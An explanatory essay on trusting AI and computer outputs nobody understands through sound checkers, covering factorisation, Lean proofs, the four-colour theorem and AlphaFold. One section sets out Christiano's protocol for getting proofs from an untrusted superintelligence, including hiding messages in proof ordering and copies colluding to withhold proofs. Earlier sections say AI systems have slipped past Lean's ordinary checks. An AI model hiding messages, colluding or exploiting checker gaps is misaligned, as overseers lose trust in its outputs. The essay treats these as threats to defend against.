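# Trusting AI solutions nobody understands when a cheap check exists: proofs, algorithms, constructions and protein structures

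## What makes an answer checkable without understanding it

AI systems now produce proofs too long for anyone to read, algorithms based on no idea that people recognise, and protein structures without explanations. People still accept many of these answers because a separate test examines the answer itself, regardless of where it came from. In September 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic announced that AI had written out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines that a computer could check (Thomas Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, but nobody is going to read this version, which would take five months at a line a second, day and night.

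An *alien solution* is a machine output whose reasoning or form people cannot follow well enough to judge it by reading. A *checker* is a procedure, program or experiment that accepts or rejects a proposed answer regardless of who proposed it. Some checkers, but not all, are trustworthy enough that nobody needs to understand the answers they accept. How trustworthy a checker is depends little on how strange the answer is.

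### Factors and primes

On 31 October 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole presented a paper to the American Mathematical Society about the number 2⁶⁷ − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Marin Mersenne had listed it as a prime in the seventeenth century. Cole had found that

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

When E. T. Bell asked Cole in 1911 how long the factoring had taken, he answered "Three years of Sundays", according to the Mathematical Association of America. *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (Cole, 1903) describes the search. Cole first worked out that any factor had to leave a remainder of 1 or 1207 on division by 1608. He added more restrictions of that kind and sifted the first sixteen million numbers, but found no factor, because the smaller one is about twelve times larger than that. He then looked for two squares whose difference was the number, because x² − y²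 equals (x − y)(x + y), and arrived at 381,015,982,504² − 380,822,274,783². Cole's number has 21 digits. Even in 1970, with computers, factoring "hard" numbers of 20 digits was barely possible, as Pomerance recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves*.

Checking the answer takes one multiplication. As Pratt (1975) retells the story in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, Cole convinced a large audience in a few minutes by silently writing down the arithmetic.

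The French mathematician Édouard Lucas doubted Mersenne before Cole did. He announced that his calculations pointed to 2⁶⁷ − 1 being composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself. But his method produced no factors, so anyone who wanted to rely on his result had to trust his arithmetic or repeat it. *How Cole factored 2⁶⁷ − 1 in 1903*, an annotated reading of the paper, contrasts this with a factorisation, which requires no such trust. Once Cole had given the factors, anyone could confirm that the number was composite by multiplying them, without relying on either man.

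The opposite claim, that some large number is *prime*, looks much harder to check because there are no factors to show. Somebody could report having tried every possible divisor, but for a number the size of Cole's that means about twelve billion candidates, and the audience would have to trust the report. The claim needs a *certificate*, which is extra data delivered with an answer that makes the answer quick to check.

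Pratt found one. To certify that p is prime, the proposer supplies a number x and the prime factors of p − 1. The checker multiplies the factors together to confirm that they give p − 1, and then does two kinds of sum:

- x raised to the power p − 1 must leave remainder 1 on division by p.
- For each prime factor q of p − 1, x raised to the power (p − 1)/q must leave a remainder other than 1.

Let p = 23 and x = 5. The prime factors of p − 1 = 22 are 2 and 11. Dividing 5²² by 23 leaves remainder 1, as required, while 5¹¹ and 5² leave 22 and 2 rather than 1. So 23 is prime, provided that 2 and 11 are.

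These sums prove that p is prime because they show that no power of x smaller than p − 1 leaves remainder 1. If one did, the smallest such power would divide p − 1, and so would divide (p − 1)/q for some q on the list. Raising x to the power (p − 1)/q would then also leave remainder 1, which the second kind of sum rules out. The powers of x therefore run through p − 1 different remainders before they repeat, so they include every number from 1 to p − 1. None of those remainders can share a factor with p, since each comes from a power of x and some further power brings it back to 1. So no number between 1 and p divides p, and this holds however the proposer found x.

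The check depends on the listed factors being prime, and a cheat could exploit that. Suppose a cheat wants to pass off 9 as a prime. Since p − 1 is 8, the cheat lists 8 as its only "prime" factor and offers x = 8. Dividing 8⁸ by 9 leaves remainder 1, and dividing 8¹ by 9 leaves 8, so both calculations give the required results even though 9 is not prime. In *m127 certificate*, a worked example for the much larger prime 2¹²⁷ − 1, a sceptical friend raises the same worry about composite numbers in the list. Pratt's remedy is to demand a certificate for every factor on the list, then for the factors used in those certificates, and so on down to 2. This exposes the forgery because nobody can produce a certificate for 8.

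A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong answer, even one built to deceive it. Without the extra requirement, Pratt's check would still work for honest proposers, but it would be unsound.

Pratt's certificates are short, with no prime p needing more than about 4 log₂ p lines. His example for 474,397,531, where p − 1 is 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³, takes 23 lines, and a thousand-digit prime needs at most roughly 13,300, each a routine calculation. Pratt thought a pocket calculator that could do the key step for numbers of several hundred bits should sell for about $100. He also proved that the system is sound and that every prime has a certificate, and Wimmer and Noschinski later checked those proofs by computer in *Pratt's Primality Certificates* (2013). The modern AKS test can decide whether a number is prime in reasonable time without a certificate, but according to Wikipedia it takes more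 computation in practice than checking one of Pratt's certificates.

Computer scientists use the name *NP* for the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. More exactly, NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in a time bounded by some fixed power of the length of the question. "Is this number composite?" is in NP because a factorisation like Cole's certifies a "yes". Pratt showed that "Is this number prime?" is in NP too. Membership in NP does not guarantee that anybody can find a certificate, and "no" answers may have no short certificate.

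In much of everyday mathematics, answers are also easier to check than to find. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the example of differential equations, where students learn solution techniques without being shown why they work. This hardly matters, because they can check a solution by substituting it into the equation. Some optimisation methods return both an answer and a certificate that no better one exists. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. People dispute how far the gap between finding and checking extends outside mathematics.

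### When the source stops mattering

Cole's audience could have ignored everything about Cole. For that to be reasonable with a machine's answer, four things have to be true.

1. **The check is sound against hostile inputs.** Catching honest slips is not enough. A system that searches for whatever passes will end up in a gap in the checker if the gap is easier to reach than a correct answer, and it needs no wish to deceive anyone. The developers of Lean, the proof assistant described below, draw the line in the same place. In their reference manual, "malicious" proofs are those that trick the user or exploit bugs, and the category includes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

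2. **The specification says what people want.** The *specification* is the precise claim that the checker tests. It may differ from what people meant, and no checker can notice that. The current edition of the Lean manual puts this limit up front: the software can establish that someone has proved a statement, and cannot establish that it is the statement they intended.

3. **The checker runs out of the proposer's reach.** If the proposer's own code runs where the check runs, it may be able to change the check, the claim or the reported verdict. Then soundness on paper is worth very little.

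4. **People rely only on the property that the checker tested.** Cole's multiplication establishes that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite. It does not establish that the two factors are prime, or that Cole's method would work on the next number.

The last condition is easy to break without noticing. Someone can prove in Lean that a program always gives the right output, and then run a compiled version of the program. The proof covers the program only as Lean's logic describes it. As *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, anyone who relies on the compiled version is also trusting the compiler.

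The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for an accepted answer to be right. For Cole's result, it is long multiplication. Most checkers have a larger trusted base, and the four conditions help identify what is in it. If all four hold, an accepted answer is right even if the proposer is a fraud or a random number generator. If one fails, acceptance may still be decent evidence, but how much to trust it also depends on whether the proposer could have found the weak spot and whether anything pushed it to look there.

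### How Lean checks a proof

A factoring answer is easy to check because it is a pair of numbers. Most mathematical claims need an argument, and a computer can check an argument as mechanically only if every step is written in a language it can test. Software that checks arguments this way is called a *proof assistant*. Hales describes Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, as the most popular one among mathematicians.

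Here is a complete theorem with its proof, adapted from Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of an introductory textbook:

```
theorem tiny (r s : Prop) (hr : r) (hs : s) : r ∧ s ∧ r := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hr
  apply And.intro
  exact hs
  exact hr
```

The first line, up to the `:=`, is the *formal statement*, Lean's equivalent of a specification. It introduces two arbitrary propositions, r and s, and assumes that r is true (`hr`) and that s is true (`hs`). The claim, "r and s and r", comes after the last colon. It is obviously true, which makes it a good example for showing how Lean works.

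The indented lines are a *tactic script*, a list of instructions, called tactics, for building a proof. `apply And.intro` splits a goal "A and B" into two goals, A and B, and `exact hr` closes a goal that matches the assumption `hr`. The script splits the claim into "r" and "s and r", closes the first, splits the second into "s" and "r", and closes both.

A part of Lean called the *elaborator* then translates all of this out of the notation people use and into a much simpler core language. Running the script produces a *proof term*, which Lean will print on request:

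```
fun r s hr hs => ⟨hr, ⟨hs, hr⟩⟩
```

This takes r, s and the two assumptions and returns a pair whose first part is `hr` and whose second part is the pair of `hs` and `hr`. In Lean's logic, a statement is a *type*, roughly a description of what would count as evidence for it, and a proof is an object of that type. Evidence for "A and B" is a pair with evidence for A on the left and evidence for B on the right.

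The *kernel*, a small part of Lean, checks the proof term by computing its type and comparing that type with the formal statement. It computes "s and r" for the inner pair and "r and s and r" for the whole term, which matches the statement, so it accepts the proof. If the term had begun with `hs` instead, the kernel would have computed "s and s and r" and rejected it.

Lean's kernel checks only the term that a script produces. A shorter, two-line version of the same proof produces exactly the same term, and a script found by a week of machine search could too. Tactics can therefore be arbitrarily complicated, because, in the words of the Lean manual, "bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of Lean as a whole". A faulty tactic may fail to produce a term, or may produce one that the kernel rejects. *Type Checking in Lean 4* calls this design the de Bruijn criterion. However elaborate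 the search, a reader has to trust only a relatively small program that checks the result. This design, which predates Lean's use with AI, makes Lean suitable for checking solutions nobody understands.

An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and three are standard. `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians group objects into classes and treat related objects as the same. `Classical.choice` supplies a member of any collection that is not empty, and together with the other two it yields the ordinary rule that every statement is either true or false. The little theorem above uses none of them. Any other axiom deserves suspicion, because one false axiom makes every statement provable.

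Lean also has a placeholder for work in progress, the word `sorry`. This passes, with a warning:

```
theorem tiny (r s : Prop) (hr : r) (hs : s) : r ∧ s ∧ r := sorry
```

In Lean, a proof that uses `sorry` would pass even if the claim were that 1 equals 2, because `sorry` invokes an extra axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove anything. Mathematicians use it to sketch a long argument before they fill in the parts. The blue tick marks in the editor can mislead, because they appear beside a theorem even if an earlier result it depends on contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through its dependencies. If the list contains nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, the proof doesn't rely on `sorry`.

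The ordinary checks are enough between colleagues, but a determined or merely relentless proposer may get past them, because a Lean file is a program. It can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it, and it can change how Lean reads the text that follows, including the theorem statement. AI systems have found several ways past the ordinary checks. For proofs that might be hostile, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes the theorem statement in a separate challenge file. Comparator then processes the proposed solution inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and exports the proof term. Outside the sandbox, where the proposer's code cannot interfere, it replays the term through the kernel and confirms that the theorem matches the challenge. The Lean package's settings also list the permitted axioms and can add a second, independent kernel.

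We must still trust the soundness of Lean's logic, the kernel's code, comparator's code, the sandbox, and the challenge file, as well as the hardware and operating system, as with any computation. Some of these are more worrying than others.

The logic is probably the safest part. Hales points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which shows that ordinary set theory translates into this family of logics, and that one of its dialects translates back into set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. A contradiction there would therefore affect much more than Lean. The kernel is software and can have bugs, so there is reason to write more than one, since a false proof would then have to pass them all. Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*, the part of the manual about the official C++ kernel, encourages as many independent versions as possible. Lean (2026) reported that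 at least three others existed by June 2026, two written in Rust and one in Lean itself.

No second program can check the challenge file, so a person has to read the formal statement and decide whether it means what it should. Even a one-line statement may depend on many layers of definitions. Most of these come from *Mathlib*, the community-reviewed library of mathematics for Lean, which by Hales's count holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. For a well-known theorem, most of the definitions will have been in use for years. Reading the statement and its definitions is far less work than reading the proof, but it is real work, and it is the step that still requires human understanding.

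### Proofs, computations and experiments

Lean is one of three kinds of checker that people apply to machine output. It can check a general claim exactly. A formal proof that there are infinitely many primes covers all the numbers, and rerunning Lean's kernel on it will give the same result.

Exact computation on an object is the kind of check that Cole's audience performed. The machine produces an object, such as a pair of factors, a recipe for multiplying matrices or an arrangement of points, and a short program tests whether it has the required property. This test too is exact if the program uses whole numbers or fractions, or otherwise keeps rounding errors under control. It also has to cover every case. Expanding both sides of an algebraic identity covers all inputs, but running a new sorting program on a thousand lists tests only those lists. Passing the test doesn't show that the object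 is the best possible. If an arrangement of 500 points passes, that proves 500 points are possible but doesn't rule out 501.

Such computations often return a score instead of a yes or no, such as the number of points or the number of steps saved. A checker whose score steers a search or a training run is an *evaluator*. The AI receives a score thousands or millions of times and adjusts to it, which tests the evaluator's soundness far harder than Cole's audience tested the soundness of multiplication.

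Only experiments can check claims about the physical world, such as that a protein folds into a certain shape or that a designed molecule sticks to its target. Their results are noisy and cover only a sample of cases. If all 20 specimens tested behave as predicted, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The specification is also looser, because a laboratory measures what it can, such as binding in a dish, while people tend to want something else, such as a drug that works in patients.

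Repeated use also makes a noisy check less trustworthy, which doesn't happen with an exact one. Suppose an assay wrongly passes one worthless candidate in twenty. A chemist who tests a single molecule and sees it pass has learned something. But a machine that submits a thousand worthless molecules will get about fifty through, and the results will look excellent if only those fifty are reported. A sound proof checker accepts no false proofs, however many it is given. So for experiments, it does matter how many candidates the proposer tried and how it chose which ones to report. Laboratories deal with this by retesting whatever passed, preferably with a method whose errors have different causes.

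## Machine results nobody could read, 1976 to 2016

Mathematicians had to decide whether to accept results too long to read decades before AI produced any. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved the four-colour theorem using about 1,200 hours of computer time. Mathematicians then argued partly about what a proof is and partly about why anyone should trust the computation. The second question turned out to have good technical answers.

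### The four-colour theorem

The four colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Francis Guthrie guessed it in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians took about ten years to notice that it missed some cases.

Appel and Haken followed the same plan as Kempe. If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken listed map fragments and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They also showed that every fragment on the list is *reducible*, meaning that one can shrink a map containing it, colour the smaller map with four colours, and turn that colouring into a four-colouring of the original. The smallest map that needs five colours would therefore need only four, so no such map exists.

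The published list had 1,482 fragments, and a computer tested each for reducibility. Robin Wilson writes in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* that Appel and Haken estimated a person working 40 hours a week would need five years to check the output for one of the harder fragments by hand. They did the other half of the proof by hand, showing that every map contains at least one of the fragments. This half used 487 rules and about 10,000 cases. Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month checking the 700 pages of working and found about 800 mistakes, mostly typos. She corrected all but fifty herself, and repairing the rest took five days.

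When Haken presented the proof in Toronto that summer, the audience applauded politely, but many of the mathematicians there worried about an error buried in the printouts. Appel recalled that another early talk, at Berkeley, divided the audience by age. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reports that people over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while people under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were correct.

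The younger group had reason to doubt the hand calculations. In the early 1980s a German student, Ulrich Schmidt, found a mistake in the half done by hand that took Haken two weeks to fix. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the proof, gave up after a week and spent a year making their own, with 633 fragments and 32 rules. Wilson writes that the hand calculations worried them most, because nobody had independently checked all of them. They used a computer for both halves because they considered it more reliable than people for such work.

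The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-color theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by "proof". He held that a proof should convince people, be open to full inspection, and be expressible in formal logic. Nobody could inspect all of this proof. Believing it partly meant trusting that a computer had worked properly, which people know only from experience, as they know the results of experiments. Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. In Teller's view, if the steps are right, it is a proof in the old sense, whether or not anyone can follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that trusting a long hand calculation also depends on experience that the person calculating seldom makes mistakes.

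Teller seems right about the word, but his reply doesn't explain how anyone could know that the steps were right. Running the program again is weak evidence because, as Georges Gonthier (2008) observes in *Formal Proof*, reruns cannot reveal the most common cause of "computer" error, a mistake by the programmer.

In the four-colour case the computer's involvement and the proof's length came together, but they need not. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to give all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter, and the third, with n(x) for "not x", is

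n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

The logician Alfred Tarski gave many students and colleagues the problem of whether every Robbins algebra is Boolean, and nobody solved it. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation*, Steve Winker showed by hand in 1982 that it would be enough to find two elements c and d for which n(c + d) = n(c). In October 1996 the theorem-proving program EQP proved that such elements always exist, after a search of about eight days. William McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, stresses that EQP did this automatically. But its proof had only about fifteen steps, each a substitution that a patient person can check. A second program, Otter, confirmed the proof, and Grabowski (2001), in *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras*, put a version into the proof assistant Mizar.

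### Checking one answer at a time

There is often no need to trust or even see a program if one can check the answer it has just given. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way of doing this for the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a program receives A and B and returns C as their product:

```
A = [1 2]    B = [2 0]    C = [ 4 4]
    [3 4]        [1 2]        [10 9]
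```

The last entry is wrong and should be 3 × 0 + 4 × 2 = 8. Freivalds's check detects the error without multiplying A by B. It multiplies B by a vector r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. If C is the product of A and B, the two must agree.

With r = (1,1), B times r is (2,3), and A times (2,3) is (8,18). But C times r is (8,19), so the check rejects C.

With r = (1,0), Br is (2,1) and A(Br) is (4,10). Cr is also (4,10), so this vector does not reveal the error. The error is in the second column of C, which the zero in r multiplies by zero.

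The remedy is to choose each entry of r at random, 0 or 1, and to repeat the check with new choices. In the example, two of the four possible vectors expose the error, and in general at least half do. If C has a wrong entry in column j, switching the jth entry of r from 0 to 1 while keeping the others fixed changes the gap between the two results in that row by exactly the size of the error. The gap can't be zero both times, so at least one of the two vectors exposes the error. A wrong C therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2 and k independent rounds with probability at most 1/2ᵏ, which is below one in a million for twenty rounds.

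For n-by-n matrices, a round takes about 3n² multiplications, while the schoolbook method of computing the product takes n³. When n is 1,000, twenty rounds take 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method. But the proposer must not know the vectors in advance, because a cheat who knew that r would be (1,0) could put anything in the second column.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such checks in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their *result checker* receives a program, an input and the program's answer, and may also run the program on other inputs. If the program is right on all inputs, the checker must almost always accept the answer. If the answer is wrong, the checker must almost always reject it. If the answer is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may do either. Blum and Kannan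 also required the checker's own work to take less time than any known way of solving the problem. This rules out using a second solver, which might have the same bugs, as the checker.

A result checker can even confirm some "no" answers that have no known short certificate. Suppose a program decides whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points, and it answers that networks G and H are different. The checker picks G or H at random without revealing which, shuffles the names and runs the program to compare the result with G. If G and H really differ, a correct program will always answer "yes" for a shuffled G and "no" for a shuffled H. If they are the same, a shuffled G looks just like a shuffled H, so the program's answer can match the checker's choice only by chance. Over twenty rounds, it will almost certainly fail to match at least once.

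### Small checkers for long proofs

Result checkers rely on some special feature of a problem, which a proof with thousands of different cases may lack. But people can write out such a proof in enough detail for a simple program to check every step. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began building a system for this, Automath, in the late 1960s. In the 1970s L. S. van Benthem Jutting used it to check a whole textbook on the foundations of the real numbers. A proof assistant meets the *de Bruijn criterion* if it produces complete proofs that a small, independent program can check. Lean's design follows this criterion. Some other systems let only a small kernel create theorems, and keep no record of the proof. One of these, HOL Light, has a kernel of fewer than 500 lines, which according to *How to Trust A Mathematical Proof* is short enough for people to check by hand.

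A draft *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, applied this thinking to the four-colour theorem. It argued that mathematicians should give the computer a larger part in the proof. They would first prove that a "yes" from a particular program guarantees the theorem, then run that program once. A proof-checking program could check their proof.

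Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, achieved something very close to this in 2005. In 2000 he had set out to verify only part of the program that Robertson and his colleagues had used. He succeeded, but the specification he had checked it against could itself be wrong. He concluded that the only solution was to formalise the entire theorem, because the rest of the proof would fail if a statement about the program were too weak.

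He used the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, to write a program that tests fragments for reducibility and to prove that whenever the program returns "true", the fragment is reducible. The proof for each fragment then only has to cite that result and have Coq run the program. For each of the largest fragments, the run covers about 20 million cases. Coq doesn't record the individual calculations, which keeps the proof to a manageable size, but a second checker would have to repeat them.

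A reader needs to read only about 200 lines of Gonthier's Coq proof, which define the real numbers, maps and colourings, to be sure that it proves the four-colour theorem. Gonthier explains in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that nobody has to review the other 60,000 or so lines for correctness. A reader still relies on the processor, the operating system, Coq and the compiler that built Coq. But people also use all of these for other work, so their faults have more chances to show up than faults in the 1976 programs, which were used only for this theorem.

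This answered the doubts about whether the theorem was true, but did little to address the mathematician Ian Stewart's complaint that the 1976 proof made the result look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". Thomas (1998), in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, called the theorem "not yet fully understood" even after he had helped to prove it again. Formalising the proof yielded some new mathematics, including what Gonthier believed was a new definition of a planar map, but mathematicians still don't have a short explanation of why four colours are enough.

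The proof of the Kepler conjecture went through a similar process, but refereeing failed more explicitly. In 1611 Johannes Kepler guessed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent. Thomas Hales, with Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof in 1998 that had about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees. After about four years their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published it anyway in 2005.

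Hales had already started a project called Flyspeck to produce a formal proof. It finished in August 2014, after roughly 20 work-years, with about 500,000 lines. Most of the proof is in HOL Light, where checking the inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor-hours. The classification of one family of networks is in another proof assistant, Isabelle, and the HOL Light proof takes it as an assumption. Anyone auditing the result therefore has to confirm that this statement means the same thing in both systems. The referees had spent years without being able to finish their check, but Flyspeck left human readers only a few definitions and that comparison to check. Few theorems were worth 20 work-years, and formal proofs on this scale stayed rare until AI began to write them.

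In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same division of labour to software from strangers by introducing *proof-carrying code*. A computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory, and anyone who supplies a program must attach a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's machine derives from the program what the proof must establish, then checks the proof. If somebody tampers with the program, the machine rejects it unless the proof still holds, in which case the altered program is still safe. Necula and Lee tried this on small programs that sort network traffic. Checking each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and happened only once, after which the program ran at full speed without further supervision.

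The safety policy covers only what it mentions. A program could carry a valid proof and still sort the traffic wrongly.

### A 200-terabyte proof

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a proof that was too long even to store conveniently. They showed that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825.

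A single suitable colouring proves the first half. It takes one bit per number, less than a kilobyte, and a short program can test every triple. Proving the second half requires ruling out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings. Heule and his colleagues split the problem into about a million parts and used a *SAT solver*, a program that searches for ways to satisfy a list of yes-or-no conditions. It ran on 800 processor cores for two days, and the log of its reasoning came to almost 200 terabytes.

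A much simpler program can check that log line by line. Suppose the conditions so far include "5 is red or 12 is red" and "5 is red or 12 is blue", and the next line of the log is "5 is red". The checker sets 5 to blue. The first condition then forces 12 to be red and the second forces it to be blue, which is impossible, so the checker accepts the line. Some lines need a more general rule based on the same principle. If every line passes and the log ends in a contradiction, no colouring exists, regardless of how the solver chose its lines or whether it has bugs.

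Heule and his colleagues checked the whole log and released a 68-gigabyte compressed version from which others can rebuild it. The check requires little trust, but it takes thousands of processor-hours. It also takes the list of conditions as given, so somebody has to make sure that the list correctly expresses the question about triples. Luís Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later proved in Coq that it does, and repeated the check with a verified program.

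### Getting proofs from an untrusted superintelligence

All these methods guard against wrong answers, but that might not be enough if the answers come from a hostile AI far more intelligent than people. Paul Christiano, who later became known for research on AI alignment, considered this case in 2010 in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He proposed running the AI entirely on encrypted data and releasing its output only if the output passed an automatic test. He added that if a problem has several solutions, the AI can influence people by choosing which one to give.

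His next post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010), describes the danger. A valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis could contain an encoded threat that tricks its readers into giving the AI more power, and a proof checker would rightly accept the proof. If a proof contains twenty lemmas that can appear in any order, the order alone can encode about 61 bits of a hidden message, enough for any twelve letters.

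Christiano's protocol is designed to remove this choice. The AI gives its proof to a filter, which checks it and reports only "yes" or "no". The filter always reports after the same interval, say ten minutes, so the AI can't use the timing to send a message. People first ask for a proof one bit long, then two, and so on until the filter reports "yes". Then they ask for a proof of that length that begins with 0. If the answer is "no", they ask for one that begins with 1, and they continue this way until they have every bit. A fresh copy of the AI handles each question. The result is the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs the AI can find. This takes about two questions per bit, though Christiano also sketched a method that would need only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long.

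No copy can fake a "yes", because the filter outputs "yes" only when given a valid proof. A copy could still withhold a proof it had found. So the owner destroys any copy that gets a "no" and rewards any that gets a "yes", assuming each copy cares more about its own reward or destruction than about harming people.

In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the copies might cooperate without communicating, since each could predict how the others would reason. They could all withhold their proofs until the questions narrowed to one that contained the message they wanted. Christiano answered that no copy would gain by sacrificing itself for the others. That is true if the assumption about what each copy cares about holds, but another commenter doubted that anyone could ensure this, since a copy might expect a later AI to undo its punishment. About two years later, Christiano wrote in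 reply to Wei Dai that the scheme doesn't work.

The problem of hidden information remained. For a theorem, people can easily avoid it if the filter is secure, by checking the proof, keeping the verdict and deleting the proof unread. They then learn one bit of information, that the theorem is true, and lose whatever mathematics the proof contained. An algorithm or a drug is different because a verdict is of little use without the thing itself. Anyone who runs the algorithm or takes the drug is also exposed to every other property that the proposer was free to choose.

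## Protein structures predicted by AlphaFold and confirmed by experiment, 1994 to 2026

The checks described so far are all calculations, so anyone with a computer can repeat them. But checking a protein's predicted shape means measuring the real molecule, and laboratories have done this for only a small fraction of the structures AI has predicted. Biologists use the rest largely because the same programs did well on proteins that laboratories have measured.

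A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the order of the amino acids fully determines the shape. Working out the shape from the order became known as the protein-folding problem. There are too many possible shapes to try them all. *AlphaFold* (2020), in which the AI company DeepMind announced its folding program, cites Cyrus Levinthal's estimate that a typical protein could take 10³⁰⁰ shapes.

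A proposed protein shape is also hard to check, unlike the proposed factors of a number. In principle one could calculate whether the forces between the atoms would hold the protein in that shape. But Jumper, Evans and colleagues explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that such simulations are impractical even for proteins of moderate size, and that physical models aren't accurate enough. That leaves experiments, which take months to years per structure and need equipment costing millions of dollars. By 2020 laboratories had determined about 170,000 structures, while databases held 180 million protein sequences.

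### What happens inside AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, starts by looking up related proteins from other species. *Starting at Go* explains that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together in evolution, so positions that vary together are probably close in space. A neural network passes this information through 48 blocks of calculation, repeats the process several times, and outputs a position for every atom heavier than hydrogen. The network learned mainly from structures that laboratories had already determined.

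Jumper and colleagues tracked how the predicted structure developed inside the network. It was right early on for one protein, but for another, from the virus that causes Covid-19, it changed several times and needed nearly all the network's blocks. These stages are not steps in an argument or a simulation of folding. The last part of the network starts with every amino acid at the same point in space and often breaks the chain while moving the pieces into place, neither of which a real protein can do. An expert can't look for the step that went wrong, because none of the steps is meant to be physically possible.

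### A contest with secret answers

In 1994 John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years. The organisers find proteins whose structures laboratories are about to determine, or have determined but not released, and publish only the sequences. Research groups usually have three weeks to submit predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. Assessors may not enter the parts of the contest they judge (CASP, 2026).

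The secrecy serves the same purpose as hiding the random vectors in Freivalds's check of matrix multiplication. A team that knew the answers could adjust its program until its predictions matched them. This could happen unintentionally if the team kept whichever versions scored best.

The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the prediction over the experimental structure and compare the positions of one carbon atom in each amino acid. They calculate the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1 ångström of their experimental positions, then within 2, 4 and 8, and average the four figures. An ångström (Å) is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If 60 percent of the atoms are within 1 Å, 80 percent within 2, 96 percent within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 84. Experiments have errors too, so the organisers treat anything above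 about 90 as competitive with experiment.

At CASP in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 on the hardest class. It scored above 90 on about two thirds of the 96 targets, and other groups outscored it on only four. Jumper and colleagues reported a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method, excluding the worst-fitting 5 percent of each protein. They also tested AlphaFold on 3,144 protein chains released after its training data ended, and the median error was 1.46 Å. This test was less strict than CASP because the structures were already public, but it covered far more proteins.

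The organisers worried that DeepMind might have cheated. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, therefore gave it a protein whose structure his own team had failed to work out in ten years, so nobody could have leaked the answer. With AlphaFold's prediction, Lupas's team made sense of its old X-ray data within half an hour.

### Testing a prediction against raw data

Lupas could have data without a structure because X-ray crystallography records only part of the information needed to work one out. A crystallographer grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and records a pattern of thousands of spots. Each spot corresponds to a wave, and adding up the waves gives a map of where the protein's electrons are, into which the crystallographer fits the atoms. A spot's brightness gives the height of its wave, but the detector can't record the wave's phase, which is where its peaks fall, and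 nobody can calculate the map without the phases.

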